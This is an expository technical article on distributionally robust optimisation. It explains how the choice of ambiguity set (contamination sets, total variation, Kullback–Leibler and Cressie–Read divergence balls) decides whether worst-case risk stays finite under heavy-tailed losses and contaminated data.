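# Distributionally robust optimisation with heavy-tailed losses and contaminated data: how to design the ambiguity set

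## What are worst-case risk, heavy tails and contamination?

Distributionally robust optimisation is a method for making decisions when the probabilities of the outcomes are uncertain. The decision-maker specifies a set of probability distributions, works out the highest expected loss that any of them would produce for each available decision, and chooses the decision for which that loss is lowest. The method developed in operations research, statistics and control theory. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

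The result depends heavily on the choice of ambiguity set. When losses have no upper limit, some natural sets contain distributions that make the expected loss arbitrarily large for every decision, so the method cannot be used to choose between decisions.

### The problem, and why the data average is not enough

A decision x leads to a loss f_x(ξ) when the outcome is ξ. For a shopkeeper, x might be the number of units ordered, ξ the demand, and f_x(ξ) the cost of unsold stock or missed sales. If she knew the true distribution P₀ of demand, she would minimise the expected loss under P₀. She has only n past observations ξ₁, …, ξₙ, so the obvious substitute is to minimise the average loss over them, (1/n) Σ f_x(ξᵢ).

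With enough data this works. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, recall that under standard conditions the minimiser of the data average converges to the true best decision as n grows. With limited data it disappoints, and in a predictable direction. For any fixed decision the average is too high in some samples and too low in others, and the errors cancel. But the minimiser goes to whichever decision has the lowest average, and so favours decisions that looked good by luck. In symbols,

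E[ min over x of (1/n) Σ f_x(ξᵢ) ] ≤ min over x of E[f_x(ξ)],

where the outer expectation on the left runs over possible samples and the one on the right is taken under P₀. The promised cost is therefore too low on average, even if the next batch of data comes from exactly the same distribution as the first. Operations researchers call this the optimizer's curse; it is a close relative of overfitting in statistics.

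A further reason for distrust is that the distribution that produced the data may differ from the one in which the decision operates. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna, 2024) points out that this mismatch usually persists however much data one collects, whereas sampling error shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n.

The robust problem replaces the unknown expectation by the worst one in a set 𝒜:

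min over x of sup over Q ∈ 𝒜 of E_Q[f_x(ξ)].

The set 𝒜 is the *ambiguity set*, and the inner supremum over Q is the *worst-case risk* of the decision x. It is a supremum rather than a maximum because there may be no single worst distribution, only a sequence of ever worse ones. The neighbouring field of imprecise probability has other names for the same objects. A closed convex set of plausible distributions is a *credal set*, and the largest expectation over it is the *upper expectation*. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to carry results from one field to the other.

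Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn say that a good ambiguity set should be large enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, but small enough to exclude pathological distributions that would make the decision-maker too cautious. These two demands conflict, and heavy tails make both harder to meet.

### Heavy tails

A loss L is *heavy-tailed*, in the sense used throughout, if the probability of exceeding a high threshold t falls like a power of t:

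P(L > t) ≈ t^(−α) for large t.

The exponent α is the *tail index*, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The precise form of this power-law behaviour is regular variation, which *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) uses as its basic description of tails. Regular variation means that, for any c > 0, the ratio P(L > ct)/P(L > t) approaches c^(−α) as t grows. This definition allows the power to be multiplied by slowly changing factors, such as logarithms.

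The tail index settles which moments exist. For a non-negative loss the moment of order k is

E[L^k] = ∫ k t^(k−1) P(L > t) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity,

and with a power tail the integrand behaves like t^(k−1−α). The area under that curve is finite when k is below α and infinite when k is above it. So a loss with α = 1.5 has a mean but no finite variance, and a loss with α = 0.8 does not even have a finite mean.

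One example will serve from here on. Let L be a loss with

P(L > t) = t^(−3) for t ≥ 1,

so that L is never below 1 and α = 3. Doubling the threshold divides the probability of exceeding it by eight. The moment of order k is 3/(3 − k) for k below 3, which gives a mean of 1.5, a second moment of 3 and a variance of 3 − 1.5² = 0.75. The third moment is infinite.

The loss L exceeds 10 with probability 0.001, slightly less than the 0.0013 for an exponential loss with the same mean. But L exceeds 100 with probability 10^(−6), while for the exponential loss that probability is of the order of 10^(−29). Losses above 10 contribute 1% of the mean of L and 10% of its second moment, yet about 90% of samples of size 100 contain no such loss. A decision-maker with one of those samples has no direct evidence about a part of the distribution that matters to her.

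The loss can have a heavier tail than the outcome, and the tail of the loss is the one that matters. If the outcome ξ has the same distribution as L and the loss is ξ², then P(ξ² > t) = t^(−1.5), so the loss has infinite variance even though the outcome has a variance of only 0.75.

### Reference distributions, balls and CVaR

Early work, following Scarf, used *moment sets*, which contain all distributions whose mean and variance (or covariance matrix, in several dimensions) take given values or lie in given ranges. Kuhn and colleagues note a weakness of this approach: very different distributions can share the same moments. For example, the heavy-tailed L has the same mean and variance as a coin toss between 0.63 and 2.37.

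Most recent work starts instead from a *reference distribution* P, a best guess, and takes every distribution close to it. P may be the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/n on each observation:

P = (1/n) Σ δ(ξᵢ), where δ(ξᵢ) is a unit of probability placed at ξᵢ.

It may also be a parametric model fitted to the data, or a Bayesian predictive distribution, which averages the models p(· | θ) over the posterior probability of the parameter θ. The ambiguity set is then a ball,

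𝒜 = { Q : D(Q, P) ≤ r },

with D some measure of discrepancy and r the *radius*. At r = 0 only P remains and the problem is the ordinary one; a larger r buys more protection and more caution.

A *divergence ball* measures discrepancy by how much Q reweights P. For a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0,

D_φ(Q, P) = E_P[ φ(dQ/dP) ],

where dQ/dP is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which Q raises or lowers the probability of each outcome. The chi-squared divergence has φ(t) = (t − 1)². For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives φ(t) = t log t and Kuhn and colleagues give t log t − t + 1; the two agree, because the likelihood ratio averages to one under P. What will matter for heavy tails is how fast φ grows for large t, since this is the price of making a rare outcome much more likely. If φ grows like t^s, then s is the growth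 power: 2 for chi-squared. Kullback–Leibler grows faster than t itself but slower than t^s for any s above 1.

Suppose P is the distribution of L, and Q raises the probability of a loss above 10 from 0.001 to 0.01 without changing the conditional distribution of losses above or below 10. The likelihood ratio of Q to P is then 10 for losses above 10 and a little below 1 for the rest, so the chi-squared divergence is about 0.001 × 81 = 0.081. The mean loss rises from 1.5 to 1.62.

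When φ grows faster than linearly, every Q in the ball must put probability zero wherever P does. A ball around the empirical distribution therefore contains only distributions that reweight the outcomes already seen. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that a Kullback–Leibler ball centred there never contains the true distribution if that distribution is continuous.

A *Wasserstein ball* measures discrepancy by how far probability has to travel. The Wasserstein distance of order p is

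W_p(Q, P) = ( inf over π of E_π[ ‖ξ − ξ′‖^p ] )^(1/p),

where π ranges over all plans for moving the probability of P, at locations ξ′, so as to arrive at Q, at locations ξ. The ball contains every Q with W_p(Q, P) ≤ r. In plain terms, one may pick up probability and put it down elsewhere, including places where no observation ever fell, so long as the total transport bill stays within budget. Take a thousandth of the probability of L and move it up by 10. At order 1 this plan costs 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. At order 2 it costs the square root of 0.001 × 100, about 0.32. A higher order makes long journeys dearer relative to short ones.

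The last tool is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the mean loss over the worst share β of outcomes. For a loss f whose distribution has no jumps,

CVaR_β(f) = E_P[ f | f ≥ v ], where P(f ≥ v) = β,

and the threshold v is the value at risk. A formula that works in general, and which optimisers prefer because it is convex, is the infimum over u of u + (1/β) E_P[max(f − u, 0)]. For L at β = 0.001 the threshold is 10 and the CVaR is 15. CVaR is also a worst-case risk in disguise: it equals the largest expected loss over all Q that raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1/β.

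### Contamination, before the decision and after it

Peter Huber's model of 1964 is the classical description of data or conditions that are mostly sound. A share 1 − ε of the probability comes from the distribution one cares about, and the rest from anywhere:

(1 − ε) P₀ + ε H.

In Huber's original paper, P₀ was normal, the *contamination share* ε was known and H was unknown. H can be any distribution, so it may lie a million units from the rest of the data. Later authors also studied stronger corruption, in which an adversary sees all n observations and replaces up to εn of them with points of her choosing.

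The formula does not specify whether the corruption affects the training data or the conditions in which the decision is used, and these are different problems. In *training contamination*, the observations come from the mixture, but the decision will operate under the clean P₀. This happens, for example, when a clerk occasionally types an extra zero into the sales record. In *deployment contamination*, the records are clean, but the decision will operate under the mixture. For example, next year's demand might follow the old pattern except on a small share of days unlike any in the records.

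Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, explain the difference between deployment and training contamination by whether the decision comes before or after the disturbance. Deployment contamination occurs after the decision, so it is prudent to guard against the worst case by minimising a maximum. With training contamination, the data are already damaged when the statistician chooses, and the statistician can try to undo the damage by minimising over both decisions and plausible clean distributions, a minimum of a minimum. They call the first approach pessimistic and the second optimistic.

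Each has its own set around the reference distribution. The *forward contamination set* holds everything that P could turn into:

{ (1 − ε) P + ε R : R any distribution }.

The *reverse contamination set* holds everything that P could have been before contamination:

{ Q : P = (1 − ε) Q + ε R for some distribution R }.

The reverse set contains the distributions obtained by trimming a share ε of the probability of P and rescaling the rest. The forward set suits contamination at deployment, while the reverse set suits contamination in the training data. The same application can have both kinds of contamination.

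### A rare extreme or an outlier?

Suppose a sample of 100 losses contains one reading of 40. That reading contributes 0.4 to the average, which is typically near 1.9 with it and 1.5 without it.

If the reading is a typing error, the analyst should discard it or reduce its influence, as in robust statistics. If it is a real loss, it may be the most valuable observation in the file, and discarding it would hide the danger that the decision-maker wants to survive. Robust optimisation tends to treat the reading as a real loss. Blanchet and colleagues show that the worst distribution in a small divergence ball gives more weight to observations with above-average losses and less to the others.

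The data alone cannot show whether a loss above 40 is genuine or a recording error. If the losses follow the running example, the chance that any of 100 exceeds 40 is about 1 in 640, so it is reasonable to suspect an error. If the tail index is 1.5 instead of 3, with the same starting point at 1, the chance is about one in three and such a loss is unremarkable. Chan and colleagues make the general point that an artificial outlier cannot be distinguished from a genuine observation as long as the true distribution may be anything. Removing outliers becomes possible only if one assumes that the true distribution belongs to a class that does not itself produce such values, such as the normal distributions. Heavy-tailed distributions mostly do produce them, which is why heavy tails and contamination are much harder to handle together than separately.

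### Notation

Two of the letters below belong to a construction by Chen and colleagues. A *bulk set* Ξ₀ is a bounded region, learned from data, that holds most of the probability. The guarantee for it has the form

Pr{ P₀(Ξ₀) ≥ 1 − γ } ≥ 1 − δ,

so that γ, the tail budget, is the most probability allowed outside the region, and δ is the chance that the sample was misleading and the guarantee fails.

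The literature has no common notation, and the same letter means quite different things in different papers.

| Letter | Meaning throughout | Other meanings in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| α | tail index | corruption share in Chan and colleagues; 1 − α is a confidence level in Blanchet and colleagues |
| β | share of outcomes averaged in CVaR | failure probability in Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn; a divergence's growth power in Kuhn and colleagues |
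| γ | tail budget | a transport plan in Chan and colleagues |
| δ | failure probability | radius in Deo and in Blanchet and colleagues |
| ε | contamination share | |
| r | radius | also the rate at which failure becomes rarer with more data, in Chan and colleagues |
| p | Wasserstein order | the norm in a penalty term in Blanchet and colleagues |
| s | growth power of a divergence | a score that shapes the bulk set in Chen and colleagues |
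| k | moment order | the cut-off in Huber's loss function in Blanchet and colleagues |

Deo and Chen and colleagues use the CVaR subscript differently. Deo writes 1 − β for an average over the worst share β of outcomes. Chen and colleagues write 1 − ε for the share averaged, so with ε = 0.05 their CVaR covers the worst 95 per cent of outcomes, not the worst 5 per cent.

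## Why can a small share of contamination make worst-case risk infinite?

The forward contamination set lets a share ε of the probability follow any distribution. If the loss has no upper limit, this makes the worst-case risk infinite, whether ε is one in ten or one in a million.

Every Q in the set has the form (1 − ε)P + εR, so its expected loss splits into two parts:

E_Q[f_x] = (1 − ε) E_P[f_x] + ε E_R[f_x].

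Only the second part depends on R. The average loss under R can never exceed the supremum of the loss, and by putting all of R on a single outcome whose loss is close to the supremum one can come as near to it as one likes. The worst-case risk is therefore

sup over Q of E_Q[f_x] = (1 − ε) E_P[f_x] + ε sup over ξ of f_x(ξ).

The loss L from the running example has a mean of 1.5. If ε is 1% and the contaminated share has a loss of M, the expected loss is 0.99 × 1.5 + 0.01M, or 1.485 + 0.01M. This is about 2.5 when M = 100 and about 101.5 when M = 10,000. If M has no upper limit, the worst-case expected loss is infinite.

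Worst-case risk is infinite whatever the tail of the reference distribution P, as long as the ambiguity set allows outcomes with arbitrarily large losses. This is true even if P is normal or confined to the interval from 0 to 1. Heavy tails still matter because they make it hard to argue that the largest possible loss is modest.

### When every decision scores infinity

Suppose a shopkeeper pays 3 for each unsold unit and 8 for each unit she is short. Demand could exceed her order by any amount, so the worst-case risk is infinite whatever she orders. Minimising it therefore gives her no reason to prefer a sensible order to ordering nothing.

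Making the contamination share ε smaller does not help. At ε = 0 the problem is the ordinary one and can be solved, but at any positive ε every order has infinite worst-case risk, so the criterion cannot rank them. The robust problem therefore does not approach the ordinary one as ε shrinks. The exception is when a supplier offers to cover all shortages for a flat fee. That contract has finite worst-case risk, so minimising worst-case risk means choosing it over every order without it, however large the fee.

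### Adding probability and deleting it

The reverse contamination set behaves quite differently. If P = (1 − ε)Q + εR, then (1 − ε)Q can nowhere exceed P, so the likelihood ratio of Q to P is at most 1/(1 − ε). The worst case under such a ceiling is CVaR, here at level 1 − ε, and it comes from deleting the share ε of P with the lowest losses and scaling up the rest:

sup over Q of E_Q[f_x] = CVaR_(1−ε)(f_x).

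For a non-negative loss, this cannot exceed E_P[f_x]/(1 − ε), so it is finite whenever the mean is finite. For L with ε = 1%, it is 1.505, barely above the mean of 1.5.

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A ball of radius ε in this distance contains both contamination sets. Kuhn and colleagues connect the distance with Huber's model, in which a share ε of the data comes from an arbitrary source. The clean and contaminated distributions are then at most ε apart, so a ball of radius ε around either one contains the other.

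Chen and colleagues derive its worst-case risk by separating what P and Q have in common. If their distance is a, with a at most ε, there is a shared core C such that

P = (1 − a) C + a R₁ and Q = (1 − a) C + a R₂.

The core is P with a share a deleted, so its mean loss is at most CVaR_(1−ε)(f_x). The mean loss under R₂ is at most the supremum. Combining the two bounds, and checking that suitable distributions come arbitrarily close to them, gives

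sup over Q of E_Q[f_x] = (1 − ε) CVaR_(1−ε)(f_x) + ε sup over ξ of f_x(ξ).

The worst distribution takes a share ε of probability from the lowest losses and moves it to the highest. For the running example with ε = 1%, the contribution of each step is easy to see:

| Set around P | What the worst distribution does | Risk if losses stop at 10,000 | Risk without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward contamination | scales P down by 1% and adds 1% at the highest loss | 101.485 | infinite |
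| Reverse contamination | deletes the 1% with the lowest losses and rescales | 1.505 | 1.505 |
| Total variation ball | deletes the lowest 1% and adds 1% at the highest loss | 101.490 | infinite |

Almost all of the increase in worst-case risk comes from adding probability mass. Any ambiguity set that contains the forward set also has infinite worst-case risk, because a supremum over more distributions cannot be smaller.

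Much of the literature uses a restricted total variation ball to avoid infinite worst-case risk. This ball contains only distributions that assign probability zero wherever P does. Kuhn and colleagues explain that the restriction has to be imposed separately here because total variation is a divergence with φ(t) = ½|t − 1|, which grows only linearly. The supremum is then taken over losses that are possible under P. If P is a fitted model with an unbounded tail, the supremum is still infinite. If P is the empirical distribution, the supremum is the largest observed loss, which is finite but unstable. For losses distributed like L, its median is about 5.2 in samples of 100 and about 113 in samples of a million.

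*Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance* (2022) applies the formula to control problems and computes the CVaR term from a finite list of possible costs. If such a list is complete, the supremum is its largest entry, so the worst-case risk is finite.

### A one-sided measure of distance

The forward set is also a ball, though of an unusual kind. Chen and colleagues use the *linear-vacuous distortion* from imprecise probability,

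LV(Q, P) = sup over events A with P(A) > 0 of [P(A) − Q(A)] / P(A),

which is the largest proportion of its probability that any event loses in going from P to Q. The forward contamination set contains exactly those Q for which this is at most ε. A mixture (1 − ε)P + εR clearly leaves every event at least 1 − ε of its old probability. Conversely, if every event keeps that much, the difference Q − (1 − ε)P is nowhere negative and has total mass ε, so dividing it by ε yields the contaminating distribution R.

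The distortion limits how much probability an event can lose, but not the factor by which its probability can grow. Suppose a loss above 1,000 has probability 10^(−9) under P. A distribution within distortion 0.01 can raise this to 0.01, a factor of ten million. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the forward set imposes a floor of 1 − ε but no ceiling, so the worst-case risk is infinite when the loss is unbounded. The reverse set imposes the ceiling that such a loss requires, 1/(1 − ε), but no floor.

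When the reference distribution is empirical, the floor requires each of the n observations to keep a probability of at least (1 − ε)/n, so for ε below 1 the forward set around the empirical distribution cannot contain any continuous distribution, including the true one. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the true distribution as the centre of the set, and the data average as an estimate of the expectation under it.

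### A source that may be unreliable

The forward set was used in imprecise probability well before it was used in robust optimisation. In that field the worst-case risk is called an upper expectation, and the formula derived above is a mixture of two of them. *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains* (2016) gives a more general form, which weights any upper expectation by 1 − ε and adds ε times the maximum of the function. The maximum is the upper expectation of the *vacuous* model, whose credal set contains every distribution and so expresses complete ignorance.

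ε can be interpreted as the probability that the source of the reference distribution P is unreliable, a reading Chen and colleagues take from the 2014 textbook by Augustin and colleagues. If the source is reliable, P holds; otherwise, the decision-maker knows nothing about the distribution. Shafer (1976) and Walley (1991) developed the same idea as *discounting*, which weakens a whole credal set by mixing it with the vacuous model. Wasserman and Kadane (1990) showed that the upper and lower probabilities of the contaminated set have explicit formulas, which is part of the set's appeal.

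The problem arises even with a carefully chosen ambiguity set whose worst-case risk is finite. Suppose we discount that set by allowing a 1% chance that the whole analysis rests on bad information. The new worst-case risk is 99% of the old one plus 1% of the supremum of the loss, so it is infinite if the loss is unbounded.

*A Particular Upper Expectation as Global Belief Model* (2020) interprets the upper expectation of a gamble as a selling price, roughly the lowest price at which a person would agree to pay out whatever the gamble yields. If the upper expectation of a loss is infinite, she would refuse to take on the loss at any price. That attitude is coherent for someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that complete ignorance is the right description of her position. It is a poor basis for running a shop, though, because a shopkeeper cannot refuse every gamble.

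Older work could mostly ignore this case. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013), for instance, defines lower expectations for bounded functions, and Chen and colleagues observe that much of the classical literature on contaminated credal sets assumes finitely many outcomes. Excluding a few awkward contaminations does not help either. *Reasoning about Expectation* (2014) points out that two sets of distributions with the same closed convex hull have the same upper expectations, so restricting each contaminating distribution to a single point, for example, does not change the worst-case risk.

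The reverse set has a counterpart in the same field, the *pari-mutuel model*, which *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) discusses. The model comes from horse betting and raises the price of a bet on any event by a fixed percentage, up to a maximum of one. Using this price as the upper limit on each event's probability is equivalent to capping the likelihood ratio. A markup of about 1.01% gives the reverse contamination set with ε = 1%.

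### Assuming that outcomes are bounded

The simplest way to get a finite answer is to assume that every outcome lies within some bounded region, as Jiang and Guan (2018) do for total variation balls. For some quantities the assumption is sound. A percentage cannot exceed 100, and an insurer's liability may stop at a contractual limit. Demand and house prices usually have no such limit, so the modeller has to choose an arbitrary one.

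How much the invented limit M on the shopkeeper's demand matters depends on the loss. For an order x well below M, the worst demand is M and the largest possible loss is 8(M − x), so M enters the objective only through the constant 8εM. This constant makes the promised cost enormous but doesn't change the best order. If demand follows the distribution of L, the best order rises from 1.54 to 1.56 at ε = 1%, for any large M. Once ε passes 3/11, about 27%, the best order rises to roughly 8M/11, so the invented limit determines it.

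Squared error makes the decision more sensitive to M. Suppose the decision x is a forecast of L and the loss is (L − x)². Even at ε = 1%, the robust forecast is 1.485 + 0.01M, which is 101.5 when M is 10,000, although L stays below 4 more than 98% of the time. M, a limit that no one can justify, then determines almost all of the forecast.

Computing the supremum by simulation still relies on the assumption, but makes it harder to notice. Jiang and Guan approximate the supremum by the largest loss over a finite number of sampled scenarios. Chen and colleagues show that, for the shopkeeper's costs, the smallest achievable value of that maximum is at least 24/11 times the gap between the lowest and highest sampled demands. If the scenarios come from an unbounded distribution, this gap keeps growing as more are sampled, so a longer simulation gives a larger answer, not a more accurate one. They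 also prove a similar result for regression with absolute error. Their argument concerns only the value of the objective, which can diverge while the best decision stays the same, as in the shopkeeper's case.

The shape of the region matters as well as its size. Suppose ξ = (Z, −Z) with Z between −1 and 1, and the loss is the sum of the two coordinates, which is always zero. A box that limits each coordinate to the interval from −1 to 1 also contains the point (1, 1), so the worst-case loss over the box is 2, even though that point never occurs.

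### Restricting the loss with a kernel

Kernel methods measure the distance between distributions through a similarity function k(ξ, ξ′), the kernel. The *maximum mean discrepancy* represents each distribution P by its average kernel function, μ_P = E_P[k(·, ξ)], and takes the distance ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖ in the space of functions that the kernel generates. Suppose that k(ξ, ξ) never exceeds κ². Then the distance from P to any contaminated version of it is

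ε ‖μ_R − μ_P‖ ≤ 2κε.

For the common Gaussian kernel, κ is 1, so 1% contamination moves the distribution by at most 0.02 in kernel distance, however far away the contaminating points are. A ball of radius 0.02 therefore contains the whole forward contamination set, and its worst-case risk is infinite for an unbounded loss.

In practice researchers often minimise an upper bound on the risk, such as the one Staib and Jegelka derived in 2019, which is the expected loss under P plus the radius times the norm of the loss function in the kernel's space. Chen and colleagues show that every function f in that space satisfies |f(ξ)| ≤ κ‖f‖, so any loss with a finite norm is bounded. The upper bound therefore does not apply to unbounded losses, and researchers who use it implicitly assume that the loss is bounded.

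The argument requires a bounded kernel. A linear kernel, for example, is unbounded and compares only the means of two distributions, so distant contamination uses up the radius. A ball built with a linear kernel works like a constraint on moments.

### Cutting off at three standard deviations

A cut-off estimated from the data is at least related to the distribution. Jiang and Guan propose, among other options, a box that extends three standard deviations from the mean in each coordinate. This leaves out about 0.3% of the probability for a normal variable, but for some distributions it can leave out all of the probability, as Chen and colleagues show with a small example.

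Suppose the outcome has d ≥ 10 coordinates. One coordinate, chosen at random, is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the others are zero. Each coordinate has mean zero and variance 1/d, so the box extends to 3/√d in each direction, which is at most 0.95. Every outcome has a coordinate equal to 1 or −1, so the box contains none of them.

The rule also fails, though less severely, in one dimension with a heavy tail. The loss L has a standard deviation of 0.87, which puts the upper limit at 4.1. About 1.5% of the probability lies beyond that limit, and it accounts for 6% of the mean and 24% of the second moment. Restricting the reference distribution to losses below 4.1 and then adding 1% contamination at the limit gives a worst-case risk of 1.46, which is lower than the actual mean of L without contamination, 1.5.

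Jiang and Guan also consider an ellipsoid based on the mean and covariance, and use Markov's inequality to bound the probability of falling outside it. This bound requires a finite second moment, so it doesn't apply when the tail index is below 2. Chen and colleagues instead calibrate the region on held-out data to limit the probability that clean data fall outside it, and this calibration doesn't require finite variance. They bound the loss outside the region separately.

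## Which divergence balls keep worst-case risk finite under heavy tails?

The forward contamination set makes worst-case risk infinite because it lets a rare loss become any number of times more likely. In a divergence ball, making a rare loss more likely increases the divergence E_P[φ(dQ/dP)], which cannot exceed the radius. The size of the increase depends mainly on how fast φ(u) grows when the likelihood ratio u is large. If φ grows too slowly for the tail of the loss, the worst-case risk is still infinite.

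### What it costs to make a large loss likelier

Take a threshold t and let P_t be the reference distribution P conditioned on a loss above t. Now mix a small share m of it into P:

Q = (1 − m) P + m P_t.

Suppose we move probability m onto losses above t, which have probability q under P. Their likelihood ratio rises to about u = m/q, and they contribute about q φ(m/q) to the divergence, or φ(u)/u per unit of probability moved. This ratio is constant for total variation, grows like log u for Kullback–Leibler, and grows like u for chi-squared. Each unit of probability moved also adds at least about t to the expected loss.

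For the running example L, with P(L > t) = t^(−3), the mean above t is 1.5t. The table gives the increase in the mean of L when a radius of 0.01 goes entirely on losses above t. (The Kullback–Leibler column uses a share m somewhat below the largest possible one, because it comes from a simple bound derived below.)

| Threshold t | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
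| 1 thousand | 15 | 0.72 | 0.0047 |
| 1 million | 15,000 | 362 | 0.00015 |
| 1 billion | 15 million | 241,000 | 0.000005 |

In the first two columns, the increase rises without bound as t grows, so the worst-case risk is infinite. In the chi-squared column, putting more weight on losses beyond an extreme threshold uses up the radius but adds little to the risk.

### Kullback–Leibler balls

The worst-case risk over a Kullback–Leibler ball has a well-known dual formula:

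sup over Q of E_Q[f_x] = inf over λ > 0 of { λr + λ log E_P[exp(f_x/λ)] }.

The expectation on the right is an *exponential moment*. The worst-case risk is finite if this moment is finite for some λ, and infinite otherwise. For L, the moment is the integral of 3x^(−4) exp(x/λ) from 1 to infinity. The exponential eventually outgrows any power of x, so the integral diverges for every λ.

An exponential loss with the same mean of 1.5 has a finite worst-case mean, which is 1.72 at r = 0.01, and the worst distribution is still exponential. Whether the worst-case risk is finite also depends on the loss function. If the outcome is exponential and the loss is its square, the exponential moment is infinite for every λ, so the worst-case risk is infinite too.

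The mixture above shows the failure for L without the dual formula. Kullback–Leibler divergence is convex in Q and is zero at Q = P, so the divergence of the mixture is at most m times that of P_t. The likelihood ratio of P_t to P is 1/P(L > t) = t³ wherever P_t has any probability, which makes its divergence log t³ = 3 log t. The divergence of the mixture is therefore at most 3m log t, and the ball contains it if

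m = r/(3 log t).

This share, m, adds about 1.5tm = rt/(2 log t) to the mean. At r = 0.01 and t = one million, m is 0.00024 and the mean rises by about 362. The probability of a loss above one million is 10^(−18) under P, but it can be about one in 4,000 under a distribution within a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.01.

A smaller radius doesn't help, since rt/(2 log t) grows without limit for any positive r. The ball even contains distributions with an infinite mean. The distribution with P(L > t) = 1/t has an infinite mean, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the running example is only 2 − log 3, about 0.90. Mixing 1.1% of it into P gives a distribution that lies inside the ball of radius 0.01 and still has an infinite mean.

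In *What's in a ball?*, Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) prove a general version of this for divergences that grow faster than linearly. If some distribution with a heavier tail than P has finite divergence from P, then every ball around P, however small, contains a distribution with essentially the same heavy tail. Shrinking the radius reduces the weight on that tail but does not exclude it.

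The tail of the reference distribution P determines which distributions a Kullback–Leibler ball around P can contain. Let p be the density of P. Under a mild regularity condition, a distribution Q has finite divergence from P exactly when −log p has a finite expectation under Q. If P is normal, −log p is quadratic, so Q needs a finite second moment. If P is exponential, −log p is linear, so Q needs a finite mean. If P has a power tail, −log p grows only like log x, so Q needs only a finite expectation of log x, which is a weaker condition than a finite moment of any positive order. The ball therefore contains distributions with infinite means.

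### Chi-squared balls

The chi-squared case needs only the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Write w for the likelihood ratio dQ/dP, whose average under P is 1. Then

E_Q[f_x] − E_P[f_x] = E_P[(w − 1)(f_x − E_P[f_x])] ≤ √(r Var_P(f_x)),

because the ball limits E_P[(w − 1)²] to r. The two sides are equal when w − 1 is proportional to the loss minus its mean, provided this never makes w negative. So for a small enough radius,

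sup over Q of E_Q[f_x] = E_P[f_x] + √(r Var_P(f_x)).

For L at r = 0.01, the formula gives 1.5 + √(0.01 × 0.75), or 1.587. The likelihood ratio of the worst-case distribution is 1 + 0.115(L − 1.5), which is positive for every L ≥ 1. The formula is exact for L up to r = 3 and an upper bound beyond that.

If the variance of the loss is infinite, the worst-case risk is infinite too. The capped loss min(f_x, t) has a finite variance V_t. If w − 1 is proportional to the capped loss minus its mean, and w uses the whole radius, the expected capped loss rises by √(r V_t). The expected uncapped loss rises by at least as much, because the loss exceeds the cap only where w is largest. For a non-negative loss, w stays positive once t is large enough. As t grows, V_t goes to infinity, and so does the increase in expected loss.

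The change at the boundary is abrupt. Suppose an analyst fits a power tail starting at 1 to her data. If the fitted tail index is 2.1, the mean is 1.91 and the worst-case mean at r = 0.01 is 2.33. If the index is 1.9, the worst-case mean is infinite. Few samples can distinguish a tail index of 2.1 from one of 1.9.

### The rule for power divergences

Chi-squared belongs to the *Cressie–Read* family, whose members have

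φ(u) = (u^s − s(u − 1) − 1) / (s(s − 1)).

At s = 2 this is half the chi-squared function, and as s approaches 1 it approaches the Kullback–Leibler function. For s above 1 the rule for a loss with a power tail of index α is:

- if α > s/(s − 1), the worst-case risk is finite for every radius;
- if α < s/(s − 1), it is infinite for every positive radius.

Equivalently, the power s must exceed α/(α − 1), where α is the tail index. This means s must be above 1.5 when α = 3, above 3 when α = 1.5, and above 11 when α = 1.1.

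Hölder's inequality proves the finite case. For a non-negative loss and c = s/(s − 1),

E_Q[f_x] = E_P[w f_x] ≤ (E_P[w^s])^(1/s) × (E_P[f_x^c])^(1/c).

Because w averages to 1 under P, the divergence equals (E_P[w^s] − 1)/(s(s − 1)), so every Q in the ball has E_P[w^s] ≤ 1 + s(s − 1)r. This makes the first factor finite. The second is finite if the loss has a finite moment of order c under P, which it does when α > c.

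For the infinite case it is enough to look at tail probabilities. Let q again be the probability of a loss above t under P. According to *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021), the largest probability that any Q in the ball gives to such a loss behaves like q φ⁻¹(r/q) as t grows, where φ⁻¹ is the inverse of φ for large arguments. For a divergence of power s and q = t^(−α), this is a constant times t^(−α(s−1)/s). The mean of a non-negative loss is at least t times the probability of exceeding t, so the worst-case mean is at least a constant times

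t^(1 − α(s−1)/s),

which grows without limit when α is below s/(s − 1). With the Kullback–Leibler function, the same expression gives a largest probability of about r/(3 log t) for L. The simple mixture was thus already close to the best possible for large t.

Jin, Laeven and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures*, give one criterion that covers all these cases. It uses the *convex conjugate* of φ,

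φ*(y) = sup over u ≥ 0 of { uy − φ(u) }.

For an unbounded loss, the worst-case risk is finite if and only if E_P[φ*((f_x − η)/λ)] is finite for some η and some λ > 0. The conjugate of the Kullback–Leibler function is e^y − 1, so the loss needs a finite exponential moment. For a divergence of power s, the conjugate grows like y^(s/(s−1)), so the loss needs a finite moment of order s/(s−1). In general, the slower φ grows, the faster φ* grows, and the lighter the tail of the loss has to be.

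They apply the criterion to worst-case CVaR. The same divergence balls keep the worst-case mean finite, because the CVaR of a non-negative loss at level β lies between the mean and the mean divided by β.

| Divergence | φ(u) | Normal reference | Lognormal reference | Power tail of index α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | u log u − u + 1 | finite | infinite | infinite |
| Cressie–Read, s > 1 | grows like u^s | finite | finite | finite only if α > s/(s − 1) |
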